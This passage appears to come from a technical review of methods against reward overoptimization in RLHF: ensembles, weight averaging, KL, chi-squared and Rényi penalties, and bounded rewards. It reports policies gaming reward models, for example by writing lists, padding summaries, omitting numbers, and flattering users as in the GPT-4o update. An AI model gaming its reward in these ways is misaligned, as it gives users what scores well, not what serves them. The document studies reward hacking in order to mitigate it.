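The developers also found a way to reduce the need for early stopping. Training only on tasks that require following precise instructions raised scores on those tasks but lowered chat scores. Mixing in other kinds of data, including chat responses scored by a language model, kept both high. The mixture lowered training rewards in each domain but not benchmark results, which the developers take as a sign that it may prevent some reward hacking.

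### Selection rules in 2026

Developers still rarely explain explicitly how they choose a checkpoint. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) observes that most papers on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards don't specify their selection method, and that picking the best score seen during training biases results upward. In its own results, choosing the best checkpoint separately for each benchmark, instead of stopping every run at the same step, raised the average score of the baseline methods by about 2 points.

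*PragReST* (2026), on training models to understand implied meaning, fixes in advance its rule for choosing a checkpoint, to avoid hand-picking. It selects the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on held-out questions, as graded by the judge that also supplied the training reward. This guards against overfitting to the training questions but not against overoptimizing the judge's score. If checkpoints tie, the paper picks the later one, calling it the "more conservative choice" because it has absorbed more of the training signal. Given concern about Goodhart's law, the earlier one would be more conservative because it has been optimized less against the judge.

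*ViCo* (2026), which presents a system that writes code to reproduce charts, explicitly looked for Goodhart's law. It doubled training to 2,000 steps and compared its automatic reward with independent scores from GPT-4o. The two rose together, except that the independent score dipped from 3.6 to 3.5 after step 1,500. The paper concluded that no reward hacking had occurred, but still recommended stopping between 1,000 and 1,500 steps to save compute.

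## Reward model ensembles

Anthropic's researchers compared two reward models to detect when a policy had started exploiting one of them. An ensemble builds this comparison into the reward by combining several reward models' scores.

### Turning disagreement into a score

Many settings of a reward model's weights fit the same comparisons about equally well. The random starting weights and the order of the examples partly determine which one training produces. Reward models trained with different random seeds therefore tend to agree on responses like those labelers compared, but may differ on unfamiliar ones. If one model gives a strange response a very high score and the others don't, at least one of them is wrong.

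A single reward model's confidence can't replace a comparison of several models' predictions. Suppose one model predicts that labelers will split evenly between two summaries. The summaries may be equally good, or the model may have learned nothing useful about them. Five reward models would all predict something near 50 percent in the first case, but their predictions might range from 10 to 90 percent in the second. Statisticians call the labelers' own variability aleatoric uncertainty and the modeler's ignorance epistemic uncertainty. Disagreement within an ensemble estimates the epistemic uncertainty.

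Thomas Coste, Usman Anwar, Robert Kirk and David Krueger compared three ways of combining the scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$ in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{var}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (R_i - R_{\text{mean}})^2.$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the price of disagreement. With three reward models and $\lambda = 0.5$, the three rules can each choose a different response:

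| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Worst case | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6 | 2 | 1 | **3.00** | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 | **2.00** | 2.00 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.50 | 1.50 | **2.25** |

The mean selects A because one model gives it a very high score. The worst-case rule selects B, on which all three models agree. The variance penalty selects C, because its higher average outweighs the penalty for mild disagreement. If $\lambda$ were below 0.12, the variance penalty would select A, and if it were above 1, it would select B.

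The scores also need a common zero point. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to all of Model 3's scores for this prompt would not change any of its predictions, but it would make the worst-case rule choose C instead of B. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by adding a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison toward zero.

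### The sources of the idea

Researchers were using ensembles of reward models by 2017, five years before the unhackability theorem. That year, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained agents for simulated robotics and Atari games from human comparisons. They used disagreement among the models to choose which comparisons to ask people about, and this saved labels in about three quarters of the tasks.

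Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tried to do the same for language models. They also proposed training the policy to avoid responses where the reward model is uncertain, instead of using a KL penalty. The KL penalty stops a policy from drifting into gibberish, but it may also limit performance on tasks unlike the pretraining data. Gleave and Irving did not test this alternative because their uncertainty estimates were poor.

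Gleave and Irving fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model on the Reddit summary comparisons collected by Stiennon and colleagues. The copies differed in the random starting weights of their final layer and in the examples they were trained on. Training a reward model on the 4,096 comparisons where the copies disagreed most worked no better than training it on 4,096 chosen at random. To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained a separate model on all the data, treated its predictions as the truth, and measured how well disagreement tracked the ensemble's errors. The rank correlation was 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42, so disagreement accounted for at most 13 percent of the variation in error rank. They suspected that the members were too alike because they all came from the same pretrained model.

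Coste and colleagues cite this study as earlier work on ensembles, but they credit the idea of combining several estimators to deep ensembles, a 2017 method for measuring uncertainty in neural networks, and to later work on them. They cite two optimization textbooks for the worst-case rule. They take the variance penalty from imitation learning and from offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience. Because the agent can't test actions that look good by trying them, researchers in that field often make it pessimistic about unfamiliar ones.

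Banghua Zhu, Michael Jordan and Jiantao Jiao (2023) had already proved a theorem on pessimism in learning from human comparisons, for rewards that are linear in known features. According to Aouad and colleagues' summary, a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, provided that the comparisons cover the relevant responses. Coste and colleagues don't cite the theorem, although it would have supported their approach better than the results on reward hacking they do cite.

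### Coste and colleagues' experiment

Coste and colleagues used the gold-reward setup of Gao and colleagues with open models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold reward model had 7 billion, and most of the proxy reward models had 44 million. The researchers trained the proxies on pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In some runs they reversed a quarter of the labels to simulate disagreement among human labelers. Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same data with different random seeds.

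The best-of-n experiments drew up to 12,500 responses, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. All three ensemble rules improved the final gold score over the average single reward model, by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones (the abstract says 70). The worst-case rule and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization. The mean overoptimized when the labels were noisy, as expected, because one very high score can outweigh several low ones in an average.

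Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. The two conservative rules only reduced it on their own, but adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering the gold score. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 0.2, which lowered the gold score considerably.

This seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty doesn't improve the gold score at a given divergence. But Coste and colleagues trained for a fixed 3,000 steps, and a penalized policy drifts less from its starting point in that time. The small penalty may have worked like early stopping, by keeping the policy from drifting far enough for the ensemble's remaining errors to matter.

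"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" sets $\lambda$, the weight on the penalty for disagreement within the ensemble, to 0.5 for best-of-n because that value performed best. Its main PPO comparison uses the KL penalty that gave each method the highest final gold score. A developer without a gold model couldn't tune this way, although most reasonable values of $\lambda$ worked well. Increasing the ensemble from three members to four helped noticeably, while adding a fifth helped little.

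The paper's appendix cites two formal results in a background paragraph on reward hacking. It cites the unhackability theorem for its definition and its study of whether unhackable proxies exist. It also cites Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of omitted attributes. Both citations are grade 1 because no choice in the experiment depends on them.

David Krueger co-wrote both this paper and the unhackability paper, so at least one member of the team knew the theorem thoroughly. The theorem may have influenced their choice of problem, but they name other sources for the design. It could hardly have helped there, because an ensemble's combined score is itself a proxy, and the theorem applies to it just as it does to a single reward model.

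The example above shows how this affects even the worst-case rule. Coste and colleagues argue that the rule prevents overoptimization as long as at least one member doesn't overestimate the true reward. Suppose the true rewards of B and C are 2 and 2.4. Their worst-case scores are 2 and 1.5, so neither is overestimated, but moving from C to B still raises the score and lowers the true reward. The condition guarantees that the true reward is no lower than the score, not that the two rise together. That is still useful protection against disasters.

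### Shared errors and pretraining seeds

An ensemble can only reveal errors that its members don't share. Let each reward model's error on a response have variance 1, and let any two members' errors have correlation $\rho$. The error of the average of $k$ members then has variance

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}.$$

If each reward model's error has variance 1 and any two models' errors have correlation $\rho$, the average of five models has error variance 0.84 when $\rho = 0.8$, which is hardly better than one model. When $\rho = 0.4$, the variance is 0.52. Adding members never reduces it below $\rho$. A penalty on the variance among the scores also misses the error that all the models share, because shared error produces no disagreement. When $\rho = 0.8$, most of the error is shared, and the expected variance among the five scores is only 0.16.

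Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google, tested whether reward models would make less similar errors if their pretraining differed. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. The seed determined the starting weights and which part of the pretraining data each copy saw. They fine-tuned each copy five times, producing 25 reward models per task and size. A pretrain ensemble consists of five reward models with different pretraining seeds, and a finetune ensemble consists of five with the same pretraining seed.

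The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data but diverged when choosing among new responses. On two of the tasks, two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time. Reward models with the same pretraining seed as the one making the choice also rated the chosen responses much higher than the other reward models did. Fine-tuning adapts features that a network has already learned, so reward models with the same pretraining probably rely on the same misleading features. These results support Gleave and Irving's earlier hypothesis, which Eisenstein and colleagues cite.

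A larger reward model scored summaries chosen by best-of-n higher than ordinary samples from the policy 85.3 percent of the time when the average single reward model chose them, 87.3 percent with a finetune ensemble and 90 percent with a pretrain ensemble. These figures are for single models and ensemble members of the largest size, with the ensembles averaging their members' scores. During reinforcement learning, the larger model's scores fell in many of the runs with finetune ensembles, but with pretrain ensembles they fell only when the members were of the smallest size. Evaluation by a separate language model showed more reward hacking, so the larger reward model, which was trained on the same comparisons as the others, probably scored hacked summaries too highly.

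Even pretrain ensembles didn't prevent five kinds of reward hacking that Eisenstein and colleagues identified by inspecting outputs. Policies trained to be helpful wrote about half their answers as lists, although lists made up only about 8 percent of answers in the training comparisons. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages. In a task that rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with fewer claims has fewer errors. Every member of each ensemble rewarded these changes. The researchers explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between better and worse responses, but underestimate it far from the training data, where every member may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

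Eisenstein and colleagues also found little difference between the rules for combining scores, with the mean usually at or near the top, whereas Coste and colleagues had found that the mean failed with noisy labels. This may be partly because Coste and colleagues used much smaller reward models and added random label errors, both of which make members err independently. In Eisenstein and colleagues' results, the conservative rules did slightly better on summaries at the smaller sizes. They used comparisons made by people, so their results are probably the better guide to what a developer would see.

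Eisenstein and colleagues cite the unhackability paper for terminology and as earlier work. They mention Zhu and colleagues' theorem to point out that it accounts for the uncertainty that comes from having few comparisons, but not for uncertainty about what the network learned in pretraining. Both citations are grade 1. Eisenstein and colleagues used one formal result directly, the bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n, which comes from a paper that six of them co-wrote, but it had no part in the choice of ensembles.

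### Averaging weights instead of scores

A five-member ensemble needs five reward models in memory and five scores for every response. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, proposed weight-averaged reward models to avoid this cost. They fine-tune $M$ reward models from the same pretrained network, then average the networks' weights, number by number, to make a single reward model:

$$\phi_{\text{WARM}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i.$$

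The weights of these reward models can be averaged because the models are fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights and stay close enough that the weights between them also work. Averaging the weights of unrelated networks would normally produce a useless model. Ramé and colleagues checked that an averaged reward model was at least as accurate as the individual models were on average. They varied the data order, learning rate, dropout rate and starting checkpoint for fine-tuning so that the individual models would make different errors.

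"WARM: On the Benefits of Weight Averaged Reward Models" gives three reasons for averaging the weights of several reward models: the combined model takes no more compute to run than a single model, is more reliable on unfamiliar responses, and is more robust to wrong labels. Robustness to wrong labels is the paper's argument for averaging weights instead of scores. When a quarter of the training labels were reversed, the weight-averaged model reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than an ensemble did and was more accurate on new kinds of summaries.

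They then offer a simplified theory to explain this result. In their model, a network first selects features of a response and then weights them, and a training run learns to use feature $j$ with probability $p_j$. Averaging the scores of very many networks gives the feature a weight proportional to $p_j$. Averaging the networks' weights makes it proportional to $p_j^2$, because each layer contributes a factor of $p_j$. For example, features learned by 90 percent and 20 percent of runs would have relative weights of 0.9 and 0.2 in an ensemble, but 0.81 and 0.04 after weight averaging. Weight averaging therefore nearly removes features that only a few runs learn from mislabeled examples.

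By the same formula, a feature that every run learns keeps its full weight. If every run learns to reward lists, the averaged model will reward them too. WARM also needs shared pretraining, so a developer can't combine it with the pretraining diversity that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. WARM reduces errors that differ between fine-tuning runs with less compute than an ensemble of scores, and possibly more effectively.

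In reinforcement learning on summaries, the policy trained with WARM beat one trained with the best single reward model 79.4 percent of the time, as judged by the language model that had supplied the training labels. Averaging 10 reward models instead of 6 delayed the decline in quality but didn't raise the peak. The best KL coefficient was lower with WARM, since the policy could move further from its starting point before its quality fell. The evidence comparing WARM with ordinary ensembles is weaker, because the researchers could only run ensembles of two models.

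Ramé and colleagues quote Goodhart's law as an adage. Their theory is about weight averaging and adapts a framework from research on how image classifiers and other models perform on unfamiliar data. The theory gets grade 2 as a reason for their design, with the reservation that they present it as support for something they had already observed.

### Several reward models in released systems

Google DeepMind used WARM in training a released model, Gemma 3. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning phase based on improved versions of WARM and two related methods, BOND and WARP, but doesn't describe the improvements. Some of the rewards come from weight-averaged reward models trained on human feedback, and others come from running code and from known answers to mathematics problems.

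According to the report, Google DeepMind used a variety of rewards to improve several abilities, including helpfulness, coding and reasoning, while reducing harm. The report's account of the training method doesn't mention reward hacking. Google DeepMind probably adopted WARM for the reasons given in the WARM paper, which include efficiency and reducing reward hacking, but the report doesn't confirm this. Because WARM was used in a released model, the formal link would be grade 4 if a theorem had determined the method's form. The documented theory only supported a design that experiments had already favored, so the link stays at grade 2.

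The first report on Gemma, a released model, connects more directly to formal work on reward hacking. According to *Gemma* (2024), the developers trained one reward function on human preferences and used a larger model as an automatic rater, both to tune settings and to "mitigate reward hacking". They cite the unhackability paper and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for that phrase. The citation, which is grade 1, identifies the problem but doesn't justify the remedy. The unhackability paper's theorem gives no reason to expect a larger rater to help, since the rater is also a proxy.

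Members of an ensemble estimate the same quantity, so disagreement between them suggests an error. Rewards for different aims, such as helpfulness and safety, may disagree because the aims conflict. Adding such rewards together can also give the model a new way to exploit them, as it did in the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Lambert recounts that OpenAI had included a reward model based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which outweighed the primary rewards. His intuition is that reinforcement learning always optimizes whichever objective is easiest to improve. A worst-case rule might have limited this, but only if the scores were on comparable scales and the other rewards penalized flattery.

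The extra memory and computation that ensembles use have shaped later research. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) looks for a way to estimate uncertainty from one existing reward model instead. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews ensemble designs that need less memory and computation, such as several output layers on one shared network, or LoRA adapters (small sets of added weights). The designs that save the most tend to do so by making members more alike, and members that differ only in their output layer share almost everything. In one comparison that *UMM-RM* cites, ensembles of adapters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of output layers, which fits the evidence that members need to differ.

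Lambert still calls the KL penalty the main tool against overoptimization in practice. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), a review of the research, concludes much as Eisenstein and colleagues did in 2023 that ensembles and weight averaging help but leave blind spots that a policy can exploit. *RewardUQ* (2026), from researchers at ETH Zurich, criticizes the field for adopting reward models with uncertainty estimates without comparing them thoroughly, and concludes that most earlier studies could have benefited from different design choices. In its own comparison, the reward model's size and initial weights mattered most.

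## Heavy-tailed errors and replacements for the KL penalty

In Coste and colleagues' PPO runs, a conservative ensemble prevented overoptimization only when combined with a small KL penalty. Two papers from 2024 examine that penalty. One proves that it can fail completely if the reward model makes rare but enormous errors, and the other derives a different penalty to replace it. Developers had adopted the KL penalty years earlier, but either paper could have given them a reason to change it.

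### Enormous rewards for almost no KL

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error. Its results depend on how quickly the probability of large values falls under the reference policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ eventually shrinks more slowly than $e^{-at}$ for every positive $a$. A tail of $1/t^2$ is heavy, while normal and exponential distributions have light tails.

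If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high expected proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence has almost the same expected true reward as the reference policy. A policy can therefore score extremely well under a KL penalty and be no better than it was before training, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. Neither result requires the error to be independent of the true reward.

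For example, suppose the reference policy produces a response with an error above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. Errors above a million then occur once in a trillion responses. A new policy gives those responses a total probability of 0.001 and otherwise behaves as before. Its expected proxy reward rises by at least about 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000. Its KL divergence is

$$0.001 \ln\frac{0.001}{10^{-12}} + 0.999 \ln 0.999 \approx 0.0207 - 0.0010 \approx 0.02 \text{ nats}.$$

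If true rewards lie between −10 and 10, the expected true reward can change by at most 0.02. Beta would have to be above 50,000 for the KL penalty to outweigh this policy's gain, and even at that beta, a policy that uses even rarer errors would still gain more than the penalty. Each row below describes a policy with the same gain of about 1,000.

| Errors used | Probability given to them | KL with a $1/t^2$ tail | KL with an $e^{-t}$ tail |
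| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 10,000 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1,000 |
| Above a million | 0.001 | 0.02 | 1,000 |
| Above a billion | 0.000001 | 0.00003 | 1,000 |

With the exponential tail, an error of $t$ is so rare that giving it probability $p$ takes about $pt$ nats of KL divergence. This also raises the average reward by about $pt$, so each point of reward gained this way takes about one nat, however rare the error. A limit of 0.02 nats would let the average error rise by only about 0.2.

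### Light tails and independence

Kwa and colleagues also prove that the expected true reward at the optimum of the penalized objective grows without limit as beta approaches zero, provided that the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed and the true reward has no upper limit.

The formula for the optimal policy suggests why, since it multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{(V+X)/\beta}$, which equals $e^{V/\beta} \times e^{X/\beta}$. If $V$ and $X$ are independent, the second factor doesn't change the distribution of true reward. The policy therefore reaches the same true reward as if it had trained on the true reward alone with the same $\beta$, but its KL divergence is higher because it also favors responses with high error.

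Without independence, the result can fail even if the error averages zero at every level of true reward. In one of the paper's examples, the true reward follows a standard normal distribution. The error is also normal, with a variance of 4, but only for responses whose true reward is between −1 and 1. All other responses have no error. Nearly all the responses with very high proxy scores then come from the noisy middle group, so selecting for high scores never raises the average true reward above 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the calculation gives 1.)

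Independence between a reward model's errors and the quality of the answers is a strong assumption. If a model overrates long answers, for instance, its errors depend on length, which also affects quality.

### The tails of open reward models

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the OpenAssistant project. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 short texts written by the chat version of Llama 7B. The smaller model's scores on random tokens were approximately normal, as were Starling's scores on the Llama texts. One outlier made Starling's scores on random tokens ambiguous.

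Sampling 16,000 texts reveals little about responses that occur once in a trillion, so the researchers also ran a gradient-guided search for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one they found was very unlikely under the Llama model. Producing it 1 percent of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. This is the opposite of the heavy-tailed example, in which a tiny divergence produced a huge reward. The researchers couldn't search every sequence, so they don't rule out worse ones.

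These measurements suggest that the reward models' errors are light-tailed. But light-tailed errors can't explain overoptimization if they are independent of the true reward, a problem Gao and colleagues also met with normally distributed noise. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the true reward. In that case, neither theorem would cover the overoptimization that developers see, since the errors are neither heavy-tailed nor independent.

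The heavy-tailed theorem is therefore more of a warning about future rewards than a criticism of current ones. Kwa and colleagues point to rewards based on real-world outcomes, such as trading profits, which are known to be heavy-tailed. Even then, the theorem shows only that bad policies exist. They say training would more likely increase both the reward and the KL divergence, which could still improve the true reward. Reinforcement learning also can't reinforce a response it never samples. If the reference policy produces a response once in a trillion samples, a run that samples a million responses has about a one-in-a-million chance of drawing it. If it did, a score of a million would be obvious in the training logs.

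### Bounding the reward

The simplest remedy Kwa and colleagues give is a bounded or light-tailed reward. If no response can score above 1, giving the exploit a probability of 0.001 adds at most 0.001 to the average reward.

The bound has to apply to each response. If a developer bounds the average reward instead, a policy can get nearly all the available reward from a few extreme responses while its KL divergence stays close to zero. Kwa and colleagues conclude that every near-optimal policy would then have about the same true reward as the reference policy.

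Capping the KL divergence doesn't solve the problem either, and Kwa and colleagues say this specifically about the adaptive controller that Ziegler and colleagues introduced in 2019. With a heavy-tailed error, a policy can always score higher by moving to a more extreme exploit without increasing the KL divergence, whereas improving its ordinary responses uses some of the divergence the cap allows. They think the true reward would probably stay near its starting level.

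Bounding rewards has a drawback when the true reward is heavy-tailed. A trading agent with clipped rewards, for example, has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. Bounding rewards also predates the theorem. Kwa and colleagues note that researchers training agents on Atari games already clipped score changes to between −1 and 1.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, also recommend bounded rewards for language models, but for a different reason. PPO uses a second network, the critic, to predict future reward. They argue that very large rewards make this prediction too hard, and that the critic's errors then destabilize the policy. Their theorem bounds the variance of the total reward. They cite the heavy-tail result only in their related work section, as a case in which KL regularization can fail, so the citation is grade 1.

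Their method replaces the reward model's score $r$ with $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a reference response to the same prompt and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The result is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a labeler would prefer the new response to the reference. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model for one pass through the data, then used DeepSeek-V3 to compare its answers with the ones it gave before reinforcement learning.

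| Reward used in training | Win rate, adjusted for length |
| --- | --- |
| Unchanged score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to within one running standard deviation of its running mean | 0.0% |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Logistic function of the centered score | 70.8% |

Clipping failed completely, perhaps because its limits could rise along with the scores. The logistic reward helped less with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that has no critic. This difference fits Fu and colleagues' explanation better than one based on heavy-tailed errors, which would apply whether or not the algorithm used a critic.

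### Hacking relative to a base policy

*Correlated Proxies*, by Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan, starts instead from how people choose proxies. A traffic planner may reasonably reward high average speed because, among human drivers, faster traffic usually means shorter journeys. An agent that controls some of the cars can then raise the average speed by blocking an on-ramp, which leaves other drivers waiting indefinitely.

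Their definition therefore refers to a base policy, which in RLHF is the reference policy. A reward counts as a proxy if its correlation $r$ with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. This definition is much more permissive than unhackability, because the proxy may be wildly wrong about behavior that the base policy never shows, and a mediocre result doesn't count as hacking if it still beats the base policy.

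Let $J$ and $\hat J$ be a policy's expected true and proxy rewards, and let $\sigma$ and $\hat\sigma$ be the standard deviations of those rewards under the base policy. For any policy that does only things the base policy sometimes does,

$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\hat J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\hat\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

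The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ is the ratio of the trained policy's visit frequencies to the base policy's, averaged over what the trained policy does, minus 1.

When both rewards are rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, the proxy equals $r$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can raise the average of that remainder by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Subtracting the remainder's largest possible contribution from the proxy gain and dividing by $r$ gives the bound.

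Suppose $r$ is 0.8, so $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ is 0.6, and a policy has a chi-squared divergence of 4 from the base policy. If it gains 1.5 standard deviations on the proxy, its true gain is at least (1.5 − 0.6 × 2)/0.8 = 0.375 standard deviations. If it gains only 1, the bound is −0.25, so the policy may be worse than the base.

A developer maximizes the bound by maximizing $\hat J(\pi) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$ with $\lambda = \hat\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$. The theorem therefore determines both the form of the penalty and its coefficient. If a developer used both, that would count as grade 3.

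The condition for a guaranteed improvement closely resembles Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule. A correlation is the cosine of an angle, so $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ is the sine of that angle, and the proxy gain per unit of movement has to exceed a threshold proportional to that sine. But the two papers measure movement differently. Chi-squared measures it relative to the base policy's frequencies, so the countless strings of gibberish no longer dominate the threshold. A developer can also estimate $r$ by having people rate ordinary responses, but can't estimate the stopping rule's angle that way.

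That estimate can still miss rare errors. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward, with a standard deviation of 1, except that it overrates one response by a million, and the base policy produces that response once in a trillion samples. The response adds $10^{-12} \times (10^6)^2 = 1$ to the proxy's variance, as much as all the others combined. The true value of $r$ is then 0.71, and $\lambda$ should be 1. At that setting, giving the response a probability of 0.001 would raise the proxy reward by about 1,000 and the penalty by about the same amount, so the net gain would be about zero. But a sample of 10,000 responses would almost certainly not include it, so the developer would estimate $r$ as 1 and $\lambda$ as 0, leaving no protection against the error.

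### Two penalties and five tasks

The two divergences can rank the same changes of policy in opposite orders.

| Change of policy | KL (nats) | $\chi^2$ | $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An ordinary response goes from 50% to 90%, and its only alternative from 50% to 10% | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.8 |
| A group of exploits goes from one in a trillion to one in a thousand | 0.02 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

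The exploits have become a billion times more likely. KL averages the logarithm of that ratio, which is about 21, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself. A low chi-squared divergence guarantees a low KL divergence, but not the reverse, as the second row shows. The theorem by Laidlaw and colleagues justifies staying close to the base policy as measured by chi-squared. They say it justifies the KL penalty that RLHF already uses, but a KL penalty doesn't ensure a low chi-squared divergence.

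Laidlaw and colleagues also penalize differences in visit frequencies, whereas RLHF penalizes differences in how the policy chooses each action. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked similar to the base policy action by action, but over time it took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot, the two penalties are equivalent because the whole response can count as one action. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

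They tested both changes on four control tasks and on RLHF, where a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, using the best coefficient found for each penalty. For visit frequencies, it shows the better result from two versions, one counting states alone and the other counting state-action pairs.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL, actions | KL, visits | Chi-squared, visits |
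| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −10.68 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 7.07 | 9.17 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | same as actions | 16.94 |

In the glucose and pandemic tasks, most of the improvement came from penalizing visit frequencies. Replacing KL with chi-squared made a large difference only in the grid. Only the switch to chi-squared can benefit RLHF, where it beat KL by 0.13 points, about half the standard deviation across KL runs (0.27). The chi-squared runs varied less (standard deviation 0.07), and chi-squared penalties tended to work over a wider range of coefficients. But based on the RLHF results, a developer who already had a well-tuned KL penalty would have little reason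 to switch.

The experiments also don't test the formula for the coefficient. Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of values and reported the one with the best true reward, which a developer usually can't measure. For RLHF, the range went down to 0.0001 times the proxy's standard deviation, which the formula would give only for a nearly perfect proxy.

### Penalties for heavier tails

A chi-squared penalty also fails when the errors have heavy enough tails. Suppose errors above $t$ have probability $1/t^{1.5}$, which is heavier than $1/t^2$ but still has a finite average. A policy that gives errors above $10^{16}$ a probability of $10^{-13}$ raises the expected proxy reward by at least 1,000, with a chi-squared divergence of only 0.01.

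Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose a family of penalties that can be made stricter. The Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ is

$$D_\alpha(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\,\log\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\alpha-1}\right].$$

The Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ approaches KL as $\alpha$ approaches 1, and at order 2 it equals $\log(1+\chi^2)$. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities. Taylor's 2016 quantilizer limits that ratio, which keeps the expected reward finite for any tail with a finite average.

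Zhang and colleagues cite Kwa and colleagues' theorem as their reason for replacing the KL penalty, so the citation reaches grade 2. Their own theorem supports the replacement by bounding how much expected proxy reward can rise at a given Rényi divergence, when the chance that the proxy reward exceeds $t$ falls roughly like $e^{-t^\theta}$ for some positive $\theta$. This condition covers many heavy tails, but not power laws such as $1/t^2$.

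To test the idea, they had to create heavy tails themselves, because widely used open reward models often seem light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They raised a reward model's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, keeping the signs, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the result. With the KL penalty, the relation between the proxy scores and a stronger reward model's scores became erratic, while higher-order Rényi penalties kept the two more closely aligned. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the penalty's weight, beta, was 1 at every order. Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, so the higher orders also penalized the same drift more heavily. That may explain some of their advantage, and ordinary KL with a larger beta might have achieved part of it.

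### Repairing the reward instead

A developer can also keep the penalty and correct the reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start with a human-written reward function and learn a correction to add to it. In each round they train a policy on the current reward, then ask for preferences between its behavior and that of a reference policy. Training discourages any correction where the original reward ranked a pair correctly. For pairs it ranked wrongly, training favors lowering the reward of the worse behavior over raising that of the better one, because designers usually err by rewarding something too much.

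They prove that once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, the repaired reward is unhackable under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because the policy is at least as good as the reference policy. By then the preferences have compared everything the policy does with everything the reference policy does, and the repaired reward agrees with all of them. The proof assumes that the preferences are noiseless and based on how far each course of behavior falls short of the best possible one, and that the comparisons cover everything either policy does. The experiments used noisy preferences based on total reward.

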